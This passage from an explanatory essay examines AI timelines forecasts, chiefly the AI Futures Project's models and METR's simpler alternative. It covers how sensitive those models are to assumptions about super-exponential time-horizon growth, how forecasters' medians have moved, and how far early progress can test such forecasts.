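Lifland, replying for the team, accepted that titotal had found some real mistakes, and they corrected the model, but he defended the assumption that horizons would grow faster than exponentially. Part of the argument is that, as noted earlier, a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon. But we can't infer from this when the curve begins to bend upwards, or whether each doubling should take 3, 10 or 20 per cent less time than the last, and the date depends on both.

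The team's later AI Futures Model has the same problem. It predicts when AI will reach the automated coder milestone, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model. Changing just one of them, which sets whether time horizons grow super-exponentially, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

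A simplified calculation shows how one uncertain number can shift the predicted date by years. Suppose AI needs 20 more doublings of its time horizon, and the next one takes four months. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, all 20 take about three years. If they all take equally long, they take almost seven years, and if each takes 10 per cent longer than the last, they take 19 years.

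The METR researcher who wrote the note thinks this sensitivity is excessive. His alternative model has eight parameters and predicts 99 per cent automation of AI research around 2032. He admires the larger model's detail and thinks some of it is necessary, but warns that complex models are more sensitive to their assumptions and harder to understand. His 2032 forecast doesn't directly contradict the forecast of an automated coder in 2028, because the two milestones are different.

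The forecasters' own medians have also moved. In the three months after the AI Futures Model came out, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The time remaining fell from nearly four years to a little over two. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists a switch to a newer version of METR's time horizons among the reasons. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly since then, and that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident.

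A shift of 18 months means that a median such as "mid-2028" is accurate to within a year or two at best. The shift is still small compared with a range that runs from 2028 to 2049, and forecasters should revise their forecasts when the data change.

### Forecasts and events

On AXRP, Lifland defended detailed forecasts, arguing that although vague predictions are more likely to come true, specific ones give people something to examine, even when any particular story is unlikely. Wide ranges can also guide decisions. In 2023, Davidson put the chance of a takeoff in under a year at one in four. A government that needs two years to pass a law can act on that estimate without knowing the date, and would act differently if the chance were one in a thousand.

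This defence works only if the range allows for the model being wrong. Suppose the simulations give an event a 60 per cent chance by 2030, but the forecaster thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the equations have the wrong form, in which case the event's probability is only 15 per cent. The forecast should then be 45 per cent.

It is also early to judge these forecasts by events. At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. It estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and that most of the predictions without numbers were roughly on schedule. If progress continued at that pace, the superhuman coder predicted for March 2027 would arrive about a year late.

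The part of Kendiukhov's model that can be checked has been accurate so far. The record on the Top500 list of supercomputers rose from 0.149 exaflops in June 2019 to 1.74 in November 2024, doubling about every 18 months, as he assumed. But every version of his model includes that stage, even the one with no singularity, so the match doesn't show which version is right.

The grading of *AI 2027* has a similar limit. In the basic equation with k at 0.5, A reaches 2.6 after two years if p is 0.9, 2.7 if p is 1 and 3.1 if p is 1.2. If p is 1.2 but k is only 65 per cent as large, A reaches 2.0. A shortfall in the early pace is therefore easy to see, and we can infer from it that k was too high. We can learn very little about p from the same two years of data, because a slightly noisy measure of A could not separate 2.6 from 2.7.
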